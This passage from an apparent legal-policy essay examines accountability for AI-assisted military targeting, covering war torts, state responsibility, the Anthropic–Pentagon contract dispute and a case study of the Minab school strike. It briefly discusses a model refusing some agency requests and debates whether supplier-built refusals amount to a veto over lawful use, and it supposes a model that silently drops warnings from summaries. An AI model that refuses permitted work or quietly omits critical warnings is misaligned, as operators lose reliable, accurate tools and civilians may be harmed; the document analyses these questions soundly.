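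Corn also objects that the law of war judges people's decisions, not just the outcomes. Strict criminal liability would punish an officer who followed every precaution and still hit a farmer on a tractor. It could also discourage armies from using software that would reduce civilian deaths. These objections are much weaker if the penalty is having to pay compensation.

### More people, better excuses and known error rates

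Generative AI usually adds people between the design of a system and a strike. If an LLM's summary led to the strike on Building 14, the prosecutor may have to consider not only the analyst and the captain, but also the company that trained the model, the contractor that connected it to military files and the officer who wrote its standing instructions.

Suppose the AI company knows that the model often leaves warnings out of long summaries, the contractor knows that the screen hides the last line, and the captain knows that displaced families have moved into the district. Someone with all three facts would see that the strike was dangerous. But Article 30 concerns the mental state of each accused person, so a prosecutor can't add together what different people knew. Knowledge could be divided this way with older software too, but generative AI makes it more likely when several companies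 supply different parts of the system.

A written assessment that gives plausible reasons also provides the captain with a better excuse than a score alone would. The captain can show the court that the assessment described crates, tyre tracks and a rocket launcher, and explain that it seemed convincing. Even if relying on it was unwise, it supports the captain's claim to have sincerely believed the building was a rocket store.

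The same software can provide evidence against its users. If the captain received a warning about families and then asked the model to remove them from the assessment, the log would seriously weaken a claim of good faith. Commanders who instruct an AI agent in ordinary language may also leave a clearer record of their intentions than commanders who press a launch button. An order to "treat every vehicle on the road as hostile" would be valuable evidence for a prosecutor.

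Known error rates are harder to interpret. Suppose tests show that an LLM wrongly describes one occupied building in every 100 it clears for attack, and nobody catches these errors. A captain who approves one strike has a 99% chance of hitting an empty building. If the errors are independent, the probability that at least one of n strikes hits an occupied building is

1 − 0.99^n

If each strike independently has a 1% chance of killing someone by mistake, a campaign of 1,000 strikes has a more than 99.99% chance of at least one such mistake, and ten are expected. A general who knows the error rate and approves the whole campaign can therefore be practically certain that people will die by mistake, though not where, while a captain who approves a single strike knows only that there is a small risk.

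The general's knowledge of the error rate doesn't prove the crime of attacking civilians, because the intended targets are rocket stores. It also doesn't prove excessive harm, which depends on the deaths and military advantage expected from the particular attack before the court. But if the error rate were 80%, judges might infer that the army's real target was the population. A rate of 1% or 10% is more useful for proving recklessness, in a court that accepts recklessness as grounds for conviction.

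Lavender, which is not known to use generative AI, had a reported error rate of 10%. Scharf and Bazzy treat known risks of this kind as a basis for accessory liability. At the ICC, the rate would show that commanders knew the list contained civilians, but not that they knew a particular man was one. The reported practice of accepting 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, which the Israeli military disputes, might be more useful to a prosecutor because officers expected those deaths even when the software identified the target correctly. Scharf and Bazzy quote Sarah Harrison, a former Pentagon lawyer, who said that 15 deaths might be proportionate in some cases and definitely not in others, so a fixed number for a whole category of targets cannot establish whether a particular strike was proportionate.

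Requiring knowledge also gives armies a reason not to measure error rates. A general who has never seen a test result can more easily deny knowing what would happen than one who has read the results. Some national courts treat deliberate ignorance as knowledge. A recklessness law could likewise cover officers who refuse to look at test results.

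## State responsibility, compensation and the AI suppliers

If the munition hits a bus and prosecutors cannot prove intent or knowledge against anyone, the passengers' families may still have a claim against the state whose army launched it, because state responsibility does not require a guilty individual. The families might also consider suing the companies that supplied the software. Both options are limited in practice. Meanwhile, the suppliers of generative AI have gained some say over how armies use it.

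### Why the state answers for the machine

The International Law Commission, a body of legal experts elected by the UN General Assembly, completed its articles on state responsibility in 2001. They are not a treaty, but international courts rely on them heavily. Article 4 attributes the conduct of every state organ, including the army, to the state, whether the army used a rifle, a minefield or a munition that selected its own target. Article 7 extends this to officials who exceed their authority or disobey instructions, so a government could not excuse itself by showing that an officer had ignored the limits in the weapon's legal review.

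Malik and colleagues think it is a mistake to rely instead on Article 8, as writers on autonomous weapons often do, because its test is much harder to meet. Article 8 covers private groups that act under a state's direction or control. In a 1986 case about the Contra rebels in Nicaragua, the International Court of Justice (ICJ) held that the United States was not responsible for the rebels' abuses merely because it had financed and equipped them, selected targets and planned operations. Anyone who treated the munition like the rebels would have to prove that the state controlled the particular strike. Article 4 requires no such proof, because the officers who launched the munition acted for the state. Article 8 might matter if a government gave such munitions to a militia.

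The families must also show that the state broke a rule, and whether a breach requires fault depends on the rule. An army that uses chemical weapons breaks the ban on them whatever its officers believed. But the rule on precautions requires only feasible ones, and the rule on proportionality concerns the harm officers expected. In the case of the farmer on the tractor, where everyone was careful, the state may have broken no rule. Lawyers disagree about whether an honest and reasonable mistake can breach the rule of distinction.

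Claims against a state have one advantage over prosecutions. A prosecutor can't combine what different people knew about the strike on Building 14. But suppose the army's test office knew that the model dropped warnings from long summaries, and the captain knew that displaced families had moved into the district. Since both worked for the same state, a claimant could argue that the state as a whole failed to take feasible precautions. Facts known only to the AI company would be harder to use, since a private supplier is not normally a state organ.

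### Why victims seldom collect

A lawsuit over an attack can fail even when everybody knows which ship fired. In 1988 the USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, killing all 290 people on board. Some of the families sued the United States in an American court, along with companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. An appeals court rejected the case, *Koohi v. United States*, in 1992. Congress lets people sue the government for its employees' negligence, but not over the combatant activities of its armed forces in wartime, and the judges extended the government's protection to the companies.

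Iran had meanwhile gone to the ICJ, which can hear a dispute only if both states have consented in some form. Iran relied mainly on civil aviation treaties that both countries had joined. The two governments settled in 1996 before the court ruled, and the United States paid $61.8 million for the 248 Iranian victims, or about $250,000 each, without admitting legal liability. The families of people killed on a bus would have no aviation treaty to rely on, and they would need a government willing to take up their case.

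Victims could sue in their own country's courts, but a foreign state is normally immune there. In 2012 the ICJ ruled that Italy had violated Germany's immunity by letting victims of Nazi war crimes sue Germany in Italian courts. Germany had not denied the crimes. Immunity does not cancel a state's obligation to pay compensation, but it prevents those courts from ordering payment.

Victims are then left with whatever compensation a government chooses to give. After an American gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015 and killed 42 people, the United States paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. It disciplined 16 members of its forces and prosecuted none. Such payments can reach families quickly, but they come without a ruling on what went wrong or who should have prevented it.

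In Invezz's *Anthropic-Pentagon clash raises key question*, Boulanin argues that state responsibility and individual criminal responsibility still apply to autonomous weapons but are hard to use in practice, partly because so many people and companies share the relevant conduct. Secrecy makes a contested claim even harder, and parliaments may not know much more than the families. Malik and colleagues examined oversight bodies in six democracies and concluded that at most one could lawfully receive a report on a specific autonomous cyber operation within 72 hours of its approval. The laws that give these bodies access to secrets often exclude current operations. The study covers cyber weapons, but similar restrictions could apply to secret drone operations.

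Generative AI does not change the rule in Article 4. It mostly makes the evidence harder to get, because companies now own some of it.

### Crootof's "war torts"

A tort is a civil wrong for which the wrongdoer has to pay compensation, such as careless driving that injures someone. In *War Torts* (2016), the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof proposed an international version for autonomous weapons. She argues that such a weapon could sink a cruise ship or destroy a village without anyone having acted intentionally or recklessly. The event would look like a war crime, but no one would be criminally responsible. She compares this to the Industrial Revolution, when factories and railways injured people on a new scale and courts developed modern tort law in response.

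Under her proposal, the state that used the weapon is liable for a serious violation of IHL. A war tort, unlike a war crime, does not require a guilty individual, and it leads to compensation rather than punishment. One event can be both. If the lieutenant deliberately sends the munition at a bus, a court could imprison the lieutenant and the state would still owe the victims' families money.

The 2016 proposal may not help the farmer's family, since their claim depends on whether a careful army's accident counts as a violation. Crootof's 2022 article, also called *War Torts*, goes further and proposes that states pay for civilian harm even from lawful acts. This version would cover the farmer, as well as people living near a real rocket store whom the attackers knew they might kill, whatever weapon they used.

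A war torts treaty would need the consent of states, and those with the most advanced weapons could expect to pay the most. States have accepted strict liability before. Under a 1972 convention, a state that launches a space object must pay for damage the object causes on the ground, even if the state was not at fault. When a Soviet satellite with a nuclear reactor scattered radioactive debris over northern Canada in 1978, Canada claimed about C$6 million and the Soviet Union eventually paid C$3 million. But satellites rarely cause damage on the ground, and every launching state could also be a victim. A state that mostly fights abroad has much less to gain from a war torts treaty.

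States have also been forced to pay compensation for wars. A UN commission paid $52.4 billion to people, companies and governments harmed by Iraq's invasion of Kuwait in 1990. The Security Council imposed the scheme on Iraq after its defeat and funded it from Iraqi oil sales. It could hardly do the same to a permanent member, which can veto its resolutions. The consent objection is therefore strong against a worldwide system in the near future, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong. A parliament could adopt something similar for its own army without waiting for other states.

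Another worry is that payment would replace punishment, and that governments would come to treat civilian deaths as a running cost. The seriousness of this risk depends partly on the amounts. Suppose a $1 million software upgrade would cut the expected number of wrongful deaths in a campaign from ten to four. At $6,000 per death, the amount the United States paid after Kunduz, the upgrade would save only $36,000 in payments. At $250,000 per death, the amount paid for the victims of Flight 655, it would save $1.5 million, more than the price of the upgrade. Low payments would therefore give armies very little reason to improve their weapons, but high payments could give them more reason to do so than the remote prospect of a trial.

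Money also doesn't give families the explanation that Sparrow thought they were owed. A claims body could publish its findings, but if the state pays regardless of fault, nobody has to establish what the officers did. Crootof intends her scheme to work alongside criminal law, but a government that has already paid might say the matter is closed.

### Why an AI supplier is different from a missile maker

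American military contractors have two main defences when someone sues them over a death. The Supreme Court created one in *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), after a Marine helicopter crashed into the sea and its co-pilot drowned behind an escape hatch that opened outwards against the water. A contractor is protected from a claim about a design defect under three conditions:

1. The government approved reasonably precise specifications.
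2. The equipment conformed to them.
3. The supplier warned the government about dangers that the supplier knew of and the government did not.

The other defence, which the Aegis companies used, protects contractors from claims that arise out of combat. In 2025 the Supreme Court agreed to hear a case about how far it protects a contractor at Bagram air base in Afghanistan, so the older rulings are an uncertain guide to its limits.

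A missile maker can usually meet the *Boyle* conditions, because the armed forces specify a missile in detail before anyone builds it. An LLM fits the conditions poorly, because its supplier designed it as much for writing emails and computer code as for war, and no official approved a precise specification of how it should summarise a field report. The supplier might reply that the government tested and accepted the finished model. The warning condition could matter a good deal, since a supplier that knows its model omits warnings from long summaries and does not disclose this would be in a weak position. A supplier that has said in writing, for whatever reason, that its model is unreliable for a certain use has protected itself.

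A missile seller knows roughly what the buyer will do with the weapon and has no further part in the matter, whereas an AI supplier knows very little about each use but may keep some influence over all of them. Wei and Shu write that a supplier can build restrictions into the model or the contract, and that once a headquarters depends on the service, the possibility of withdrawal strengthens the supplier's bargaining position. They add that the army may be unable to find out why the model refused a request.

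AI suppliers have limited influence over a model that runs on the military's own systems. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives the most detailed public account of this, in the case between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Once Anthropic has delivered a Claude model, it cannot see the Pentagon's prompts, alter the model or shut it down, even during a battle. To change the model, Anthropic must train a replacement, which the Pentagon and its cloud providers test before approving. Anthropic can still refuse to supply the next version.

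Such a supplier would also find it hard to investigate a bad strike, or even to notice one. If Claude had wrongly called Building 14 unoccupied, Anthropic would learn of the error only if the department or a journalist told the company.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

In January 2026, Anthropic's special terms for military users already allowed analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations. They had always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and "lethal autonomous warfare". According to the California court, these limits were purely contractual, Anthropic could not enforce them technically, and the department had not regarded them as a security risk. While the limits were in force, the department gave Anthropic a top-secret facility clearance and an agreement worth up to $200 million.

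In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the department discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. The department, which now calls itself the Department of War, wanted to replace all restrictions with a clause allowing "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of the restrictions but kept the two prohibitions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, explained in emails to Emil Michael of the Pentagon that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably. On surveillance, he was concerned that AI had made things possible that existing law was not written to address.

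Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy on 9 January that required "any lawful use" language in every contract for AI services. Invezz reports that the strategy also called for deploying leading models within 30 days of their public release. A month leaves little time for testing, so the department would depend even more on what suppliers tell it about their models' failures.

Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns understandable, according to an account the government did not dispute, but gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a "supply chain risk", which shuts a company out of defence work, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without restrictions. Amodei refused publicly on 26 February. He wrote that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions,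 but that some uses were beyond what the technology could safely do.

President Donald Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military, and said no military contractor could do any business with it. The formal designation followed on 3 March. The next day Michael, who had written the memo justifying it, emailed Amodei about the draft contract and said, "I think we are very close here."

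Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had made two designations under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California on almost all its claims. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, given it no proper chance to respond, and misapplied a law about sabotage by an "adversary". Michael's memo had warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during an operation. The government had since backed away from this and conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin also wrote that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

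On 25 September, the appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on the other designation, by two votes to one. The law in that case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage "or otherwise manipulate" a product. The majority held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model not to perform certain tasks, even if its motives are good, according to National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*. The judges had "no reason to doubt" the company's "noble intentions", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), and they did not dispute Lin's conclusions about the narrower law. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes her as saying at the hearing in May that she saw no evidence of malice.

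The two rulings rest on different facts as well as different laws. Lin described a contract term that Anthropic had no technical means to enforce, while the appeals court was concerned with refusals that Anthropic builds into the model. In 2025, for example, a commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and Anthropic then worked with the agency to fix the problem. A commander would have good reason to worry about a similar refusal during an air raid, although testing before deployment should catch many such refusals.

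Anthropic asked for a rehearing on 13 October, arguing that the majority had turned a law aimed at hostile foreign actors into one that could reach every government contractor (The Vanguard USA, *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the full court would probably take the case, because it had reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. Until the full court takes the case, the September ruling stands, and the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' work for it.

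Michael maintained his position on 20 November, telling CNBC that Anthropic was "definitely" a supply chain risk because its terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The restrictions he described are much broader than the two prohibitions in the court record.

### What the other suppliers accepted

OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. OpenAI says the department may use its models for all lawful purposes, but not to direct autonomous weapons independently where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. OpenAI also said it would run the models in the cloud with its own safety software. In a leaked memo to Anthropic staff, Amodei dismissed this "safety layer" as "safety theater".

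The two companies' limits sound similar but differ in scope. Anthropic's prohibition would have applied even to a weapon that the Pentagon's lawyers had approved. OpenAI's limit applies only where another rule requires human control, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. No treaty specifically bans autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon's 2023 directive on them requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" but does not require a person to approve each attack. Officials could therefore loosen OpenAI's limit by loosening the directive.

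OpenAI may have the stronger technical position, because a supplier that runs a model in its own cloud environment could in principle block a request. Anthropic had no means of doing this. Such a supplier would also know more about how the military uses its model, so it would find it harder to plead ignorance after an unlawful strike.

Less is public about the other suppliers' terms. Hegseth told Anthropic in February that the Pentagon had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and his January strategy applied the "any lawful use" requirement to all of them. xAI presumably accepted the requirement, since its Grok model was in Maven by September.

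### A safeguard or a veto

Anthropic's best argument is that it knows its model's weaknesses. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from the company's understanding of how its models fail, and that he was not second-guessing the military's expertise. Manufacturers routinely set limits of this kind. An engine maker can say that its engine is unsafe above a certain temperature without being accused of trying to control the air force. Amodei also repeatedly offered to help the department move to another supplier, which is hard to reconcile with an attempt to control its decisions.

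This works well for autonomous weapons but less well for surveillance, where Anthropic was also objecting to what the law allows. A company that withholds its product because it finds the law inadequate is making a political judgement. It is entitled to do so, but voters did not choose it and cannot remove it. Another company might use the same freedom to deny software to a country defending itself against an invasion.

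The Pentagon's supporters also argue that an army can't plan around a supplier's moral objections. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, a statement for the America First Policy Institute, argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when the supplier of a vital system reserves control over lawful military uses. According to Michael, Anthropic's leaders said in December 2025 that the department would have to call the company in real time to ask for an exception to one of its prohibitions. If that is accurate, it is the most troubling part of the case against Anthropic. When a contract sets a fixed limit, commanders know in advance what they can't use and can buy something else. But an executive who grants or refuses permission by telephone during an operation is taking part in the decision to attack. That executive should be questioned after an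 unlawful strike, but would be outside the chain of command and largely beyond military law.

Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any role in operations beyond its usage limits, and the offer of exceptions may have been an attempt to be flexible. Still, a fixed prohibition is clearly better for accountability than one with exceptions granted by telephone. Wei and Shu would go further and leave all control over the models' use with the state. Models would be replaceable parts that only analyse, while government software logged their use and ensured that a designated official authorised every action. That would keep companies out of the chain of command, but also remove an outside check on a government that wants to do something reckless.

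A supplier's contractual limit is a weak check. Only the two parties can enforce the contract, and they can change it without telling parliament or the public. Victims have no rights under it. When one supplier refuses, the Pentagon can turn to a competitor, as it did within hours in February. The limit can still cause delay and start a public argument, as Anthropic's did, and Lin's ruling gives companies some protection when they publicly explain a refusal.

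Anthropic's prohibition also covered only weapons that act on their own. The company did not object to the targeting support that Maven provides, and the Pentagon kept using Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed. A captain who had forty-five seconds to read Claude's summary of Building 14 before approving the strike would have complied with Anthropic's terms.

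## The strike on the Minab school

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed a primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. The evidence strongly suggests that the United States fired them. News organisations that examined footage and other public material found that a Tomahawk cruise missile had hit the area around the school, and the United States is the only country in the war that has Tomahawks, according to Tuquero and Ramirez Uribe (2026), in *Trump blamed Iran for a strike that hit a girls’ school*.

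The strike is the best available test of whether AI that only advises people can leave nobody answerable for a disaster. The Americans were running the campaign with Maven, which had a language model built in, but the strike was not an attack by an autonomous weapon, because a Tomahawk flies to a target that people have chosen.

### The morning and the death toll

Shajareh Tayyebeh was one of more than 30 schools of that name, set up for children whose families had ties to the Revolutionary Guard, Iran's paramilitary force, or to other state institutions. Its building had once belonged to the Guard base next door. The Associated Press article *Pentagon stays quiet about attack on Iranian school* (Frankel, 2026) reports that some pupils were officers' children and others were local children from Minab, where most people belong to the Baluch minority. When the staff heard that bombs were falling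 on Tehran, they began calling parents to collect their children.

A teacher who survived put the first explosion at about 11:16 and the second less than a minute later, according to Airwars (2026), a London group that tracks civilian casualties. A Red Crescent doctor said that staff moved pupils into the prayer room after the first missile, and that the second missile hit that room. Some accounts mention three strikes on the school. Satellite images show damage to at least five buildings across the compound.

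Published death tolls differ by almost 30:

| Source of the figure | Deaths |
|---|---|
| Iranian state media, in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* | 168 children and 14 teachers |
| Iranian officials, in Stewart and Ali (2026), in *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* | More than 175 |
| UN and Iranian officials, in Military Times | At least 168, over 100 of them under 12 |
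| Airwars | At least 157, including 123 children |
| Minab's prosecutor in April, cited by Airwars | 156, including a fetus |
| Bloomberg, in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* | More than 150, including at least 123 children |

The figure of 168 is reported both as the total death toll and as the number of children killed, which suggests that somebody misreported it. Airwars' count is probably the most reliable, because its researchers identified all 157 people by name. The prosecutor's figure is close to Airwars' and replaced an earlier official toll of 168, which an Iranian official had little reason to lower unless the evidence required it.

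### How the school remained a target

The error began years before the war, when the Americans did not update their main record of the site after it changed. A wall separating the school from the Guard compound appeared between 2013 and 2016, according to an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images cited by Military Times. Later images also showed separate entrances, a playground and sports markings, according to *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), which is based partly on Bloomberg's reporting from September. The school also had its own website.

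The analyst who noticed the changes in 2019 recorded them in a tool with no link to the official target database. Staff later reviewed the building several times without correcting its entry, according to The Decoder. The database dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual updates. Its automated replacement is years late, and Congress's audit office criticised the system in 2020.

The Decoder also cites a New York Times report that the imagery used was seven years old. If so, it dated from about 2019, at least three years after the wall went up, so its age can't be the whole explanation. Either nobody looked closely at the pictures, or somebody trusted the database label over them.

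Officers at Central Command then created the coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), the Pentagon's intelligence service, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. The New York Times (2026) reports that when the DIA's data is old, intelligence officers are supposed to check it against newer material from the agency that analyses satellite imagery. The preliminary inquiry did not establish why nobody had done so.

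CNN later reported a possible reason, citing three anonymous sources. They said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and that the military ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency". The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* adds that senior commanders made this decision. If the sources are right, the people in charge knew that some of their targets might be out of date and went ahead.

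Other checks were weak or may not have happened. American procedure includes an optional step called target vetting, in which analysts re-examine the intelligence behind a target. It is unclear whether anyone requested it for Minab. The Pentagon's "no-strike list" of schools, hospitals and places of worship might also have stopped the attack. But Wes Bryant, who assessed civilian harm at the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence from 2024, told Frankel that the list was well known to be out of date when he worked there.

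Hegseth cut that centre's staff by about 90% and Central Command's civilian-casualty team from ten people to one, Military Times reports, citing Politico. The centre had to stop updating the no-strike list. The cuts plausibly removed some of the people who might have caught the error in the database. Bloomberg's sources also described shorter timelines for choosing targets, which would have given the remaining staff less time to check. A former Pentagon official went further, telling Frankel that the bombing was a natural result of such cuts and of Hegseth's emphasis on lethality. The evidence doesn't support that stronger claim, because the database entry had been wrong for about a decade and the no-strike list was already unreliable.

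### The part AI played

No public evidence shows that AI selected the school or that Claude caused the error. In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether anyone had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target. The Pentagon has not publicly answered them. The New York Times reported that the preliminary inquiry examined whether AI models or other data-processing programs were to blame. Former military officials told Semafor in March that humans, not AI, were to blame, because people had maintained the outdated data that went into Maven.

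Bloomberg later reported that, according to its sources, Pentagon investigators had found that over-reliance on AI contributed to the attack, along with flawed intelligence and outdated imagery. Palantir denies responsibility for the underlying data.

These claims are compatible because people can rely too much on software that works exactly as its makers intended. Planners might have accepted a target because it appeared on Maven's map beside hundreds of correct ones. They might also have assumed that such an advanced platform would catch an outdated entry on its own, which is a kind of automation bias. If CNN's sources are right about the alerts, at least one program did warn its users, so the problem was not simply that people trusted software too much.

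An outdated database can cause a disaster without any AI. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people, after intelligence officers had mistaken the building for a Yugoslav arms agency. The databases that should have revealed the mistake did not contain the embassy's current address.

AI probably increased the number of targets. The United States hit more than 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours. If only one in every thousand database entries was badly wrong, a staff striking 20 targets a day would expect one such mistake every 50 days, while a staff striking 1,000 a day would expect one every day.

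Some targeting experts told the Los Angeles Times that software could automatically compare targets with public services such as Google Maps and send anomalies to a person. A language model could also have searched for the name of every building on the target list, and might have found the school's website. Such a search would miss a school with no online presence, so it could add to a human check but not replace it.

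### The unpublished investigation

The U.S. military learned quickly that it was probably responsible. Reuters reported on 5 March that an initial inquiry pointed to American forces. *Pentagon probe points to U.S. missile hitting Iranian school* (Bowman, Lonsdorf and Brumfiel, 2026) reports that the Pentagon then opened a formal investigation and gave it to a general from outside Central Command. Central Command received the general's findings in April. On 19 May its head, Admiral Brad Cooper, told Congress that the investigation was "coming to an end" (Bloomberg Government, *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says*, 2026).

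The government has publicly admitted very little. Trump first blamed Iran. In June he said he had not read the Pentagon's report and did not "think it was us." Airwars records a narrower official statement that the attack "correlated" with American strikes on a Revolutionary Guard base. Cooper testified that the case was complex because the school was on an active cruise missile base, but satellite images show that a wall had separated the school from the base for years.

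DIA analysts would normally review all the available intelligence after a notable strike, but by early July nobody had ordered them to, CNN reported. One source said the review could not run alongside the independent investigation. Another said the Pentagon wanted to avoid a repeat of June 2025, when a DIA assessment contradicted Trump's claim to have "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. CNN's sources also said Central Command had restricted the interviews with those involved to a few officers, even though commanders still launching strikes could have learned from them.

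In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers intended to hold the report back until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. As of 3 December, there was no public sign that the Pentagon had released the report or disciplined anyone. The House version of the annual defence bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completing it. This deadline is weak because the 30 days start only once the report is complete, and in October the Pentagon still described the investigation as ongoing.

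### What the UN mission found

The UN's fact-finding mission on Iran is the only official body to have published findings on the strike. On 17 September it reported "reasonable grounds to believe" that American forces had hit the school and that the attack was a war crime, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. The mission called the attack indiscriminate and found no evidence that anyone was using the building for military purposes.

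"Reasonable grounds" is a fairly low standard of proof. It is also enough for an arrest warrant from the International Criminal Court, but a conviction there requires proof beyond reasonable doubt. A fact-finding mission cannot punish anyone or compel the Pentagon to hand over its files.

The mission concluded that the United States had acted recklessly, not just negligently, by directing the strikes at the building while aware of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object. CNN's reporting on the ignored warnings supports this, though knowing that a database contains old entries is different from knowing that a particular building may be a school. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) had argued in March that the attack could not be dismissed as a blameless mistake, because an attacker must do everything feasible to verify a target. It left open whether anyone had acted with the recklessness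 or intent that it considers necessary for a war crime.

The mission also gave a different cause from the other accounts. It found that the Americans had relied on unverified intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site, whereas the leaks from the Pentagon's investigation describe an old entry for a naval facility. Both could be true if the old entry made a report about the commander seem plausible. The difference matters for blame because someone must have received and accepted any intelligence about the commander much more recently than 2019. The unpublished report would presumably show which account is right.

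### Which conditions of accountability failed

As in the hypothetical warehouse strike, the missile at Minab apparently hit the building it was aimed at, and the information about that building was old.

Humans had at least formal control over the strike. People created the coordinates, and commanders could have removed the target or postponed the strike until someone had checked it. The individual officers' degree of control is less certain, because it is not public how long anyone spent on this target or whether a junior officer could have objected. There was more control over the policy, since whoever decided to ignore the warnings about old data had a real choice.

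The harm was also foreseeable. A Tomahawk's effect on a two-storey building is predictable, and the weaknesses of the target database were well known. The planners may not have known that this building was a school, but their superiors could foresee that a list of more than 1,000 targets drawn from that database would include some mistakes.

A usable record seems to exist, since the investigators found a seven-year-old note in a separate system. There is no sign that the investigation stalled because nobody could explain a model's output. It is unknown whether Maven kept a record of what its users saw and asked about the school. Without that record, the claim of over-reliance on AI will be hard to assess.

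Existing law only partly fits this strike. An honest belief that the building was a naval facility would be a strong defence to a charge of deliberately attacking civilians. Neither the United States nor Iran has joined the ICC. Iran could accept the court's jurisdiction for this war, but that could expose its own officials to prosecution, and the same UN mission accused them of crimes against humanity. American military law is more useful because it punishes negligent failures of duty. Someone who carelessly skipped a required check could be court-martialled even if no war crime was committed.

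The clearest failure is in the last condition, which requires a body that investigates and acts. An investigation took place, but the command that carried out the strike received the findings and controls access to them, and the public has seen no consequences. Lieutenant General Karen Gibson, a former intelligence director at Central Command, said in March that a commander, not a machine or a software engineer, would ultimately be held responsible. Nine months after the strike, no commander has publicly been held responsible. This is an accountability gap, but little suggests that it is also a responsibility gap, because several identifiable people seem to have had the chance to prevent the deaths.

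### Kunduz and Kabul

Two earlier American strikes help show how much of this gap AI explains, because both happened before armed forces could use language models in targeting.

In Kunduz in October 2015, a gunship crew was looking for a government building that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft's targeting system pointed to an empty field, so the crew searched nearby for something that matched a verbal description and attacked the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital. The hospital was on the no-strike list, but the aircraft had taken off in a hurry without that information.

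In August 2021, three days after a suicide bomber killed 13 American service members at Kabul airport, a drone team followed a white Toyota in the city for about eight hours, believing that its driver was preparing another bombing. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid organisation, and the supposed explosives were probably water containers. The team's missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children.

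| | Kunduz, 2015 | Kabul, 2021 | Minab, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 42 | 10 | At least 157 (Airwars) |
| Main error | Crew took a hospital for another building | Drone team took an aid worker for a bomber | Planners relied on an outdated record |
| Admission of fault | Presidential apology after 4 days | After 19 days | None by early December |
| Disclosure | Redacted report after almost 7 months | Summary after 2 months, parts of the investigation after a lawsuit in 2023 | Leaks only |
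| Punishment | 16 people disciplined, none prosecuted | None | None known |

Nobody was prosecuted in any of the three cases. After Kunduz, the military said the errors were unintentional and therefore not a war crime, and punished the 16 with measures such as reprimands and removal from command. After Kabul, the Pentagon found mistakes but no misconduct and punished no one. An American who kills civilians through a targeting error can therefore expect to avoid a trial, whether or not a language model was involved.

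The Minab strike differs most in disclosure, and AI is a poor explanation for the difference. The investigators had delivered their findings by April. A defence official told CNN that the later delay came from the need to examine mistakes made over years and at several layers. Some of those layers may involve software, but a government can admit that its missile hit a school before it understands every cause, as the US government did after its attack on the hospital in Kunduz. The reported plan to wait until after an election suggests that the delay is political.

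The comparison has limits. The Kunduz hospital belonged to an international organisation that could investigate and protest, and journalists reached Ahmadi's family within days. Minab is in a country at war with the United States, outside researchers have had little access, and Iran's government has used the attack for its own purposes. Those differences would probably have reduced the pressure on the Pentagon whether or not its planners had used AI.

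The Kabul strike also suggests that slower targeting would not be enough to prevent such mistakes. The team watched one car for eight hours, which gave them more time to become convinced of a false story. Still, eight hours of surveillance for each of the first day's 1,000 targets in Iran would have taken 8,000 hours. When planners have to approve that many targets in a day, they must rely on existing records for most of them, and a single uncorrected entry can lead to a strike that kills a school full of children before anyone rechecks the record.

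## Rules proposed to keep humans answerable

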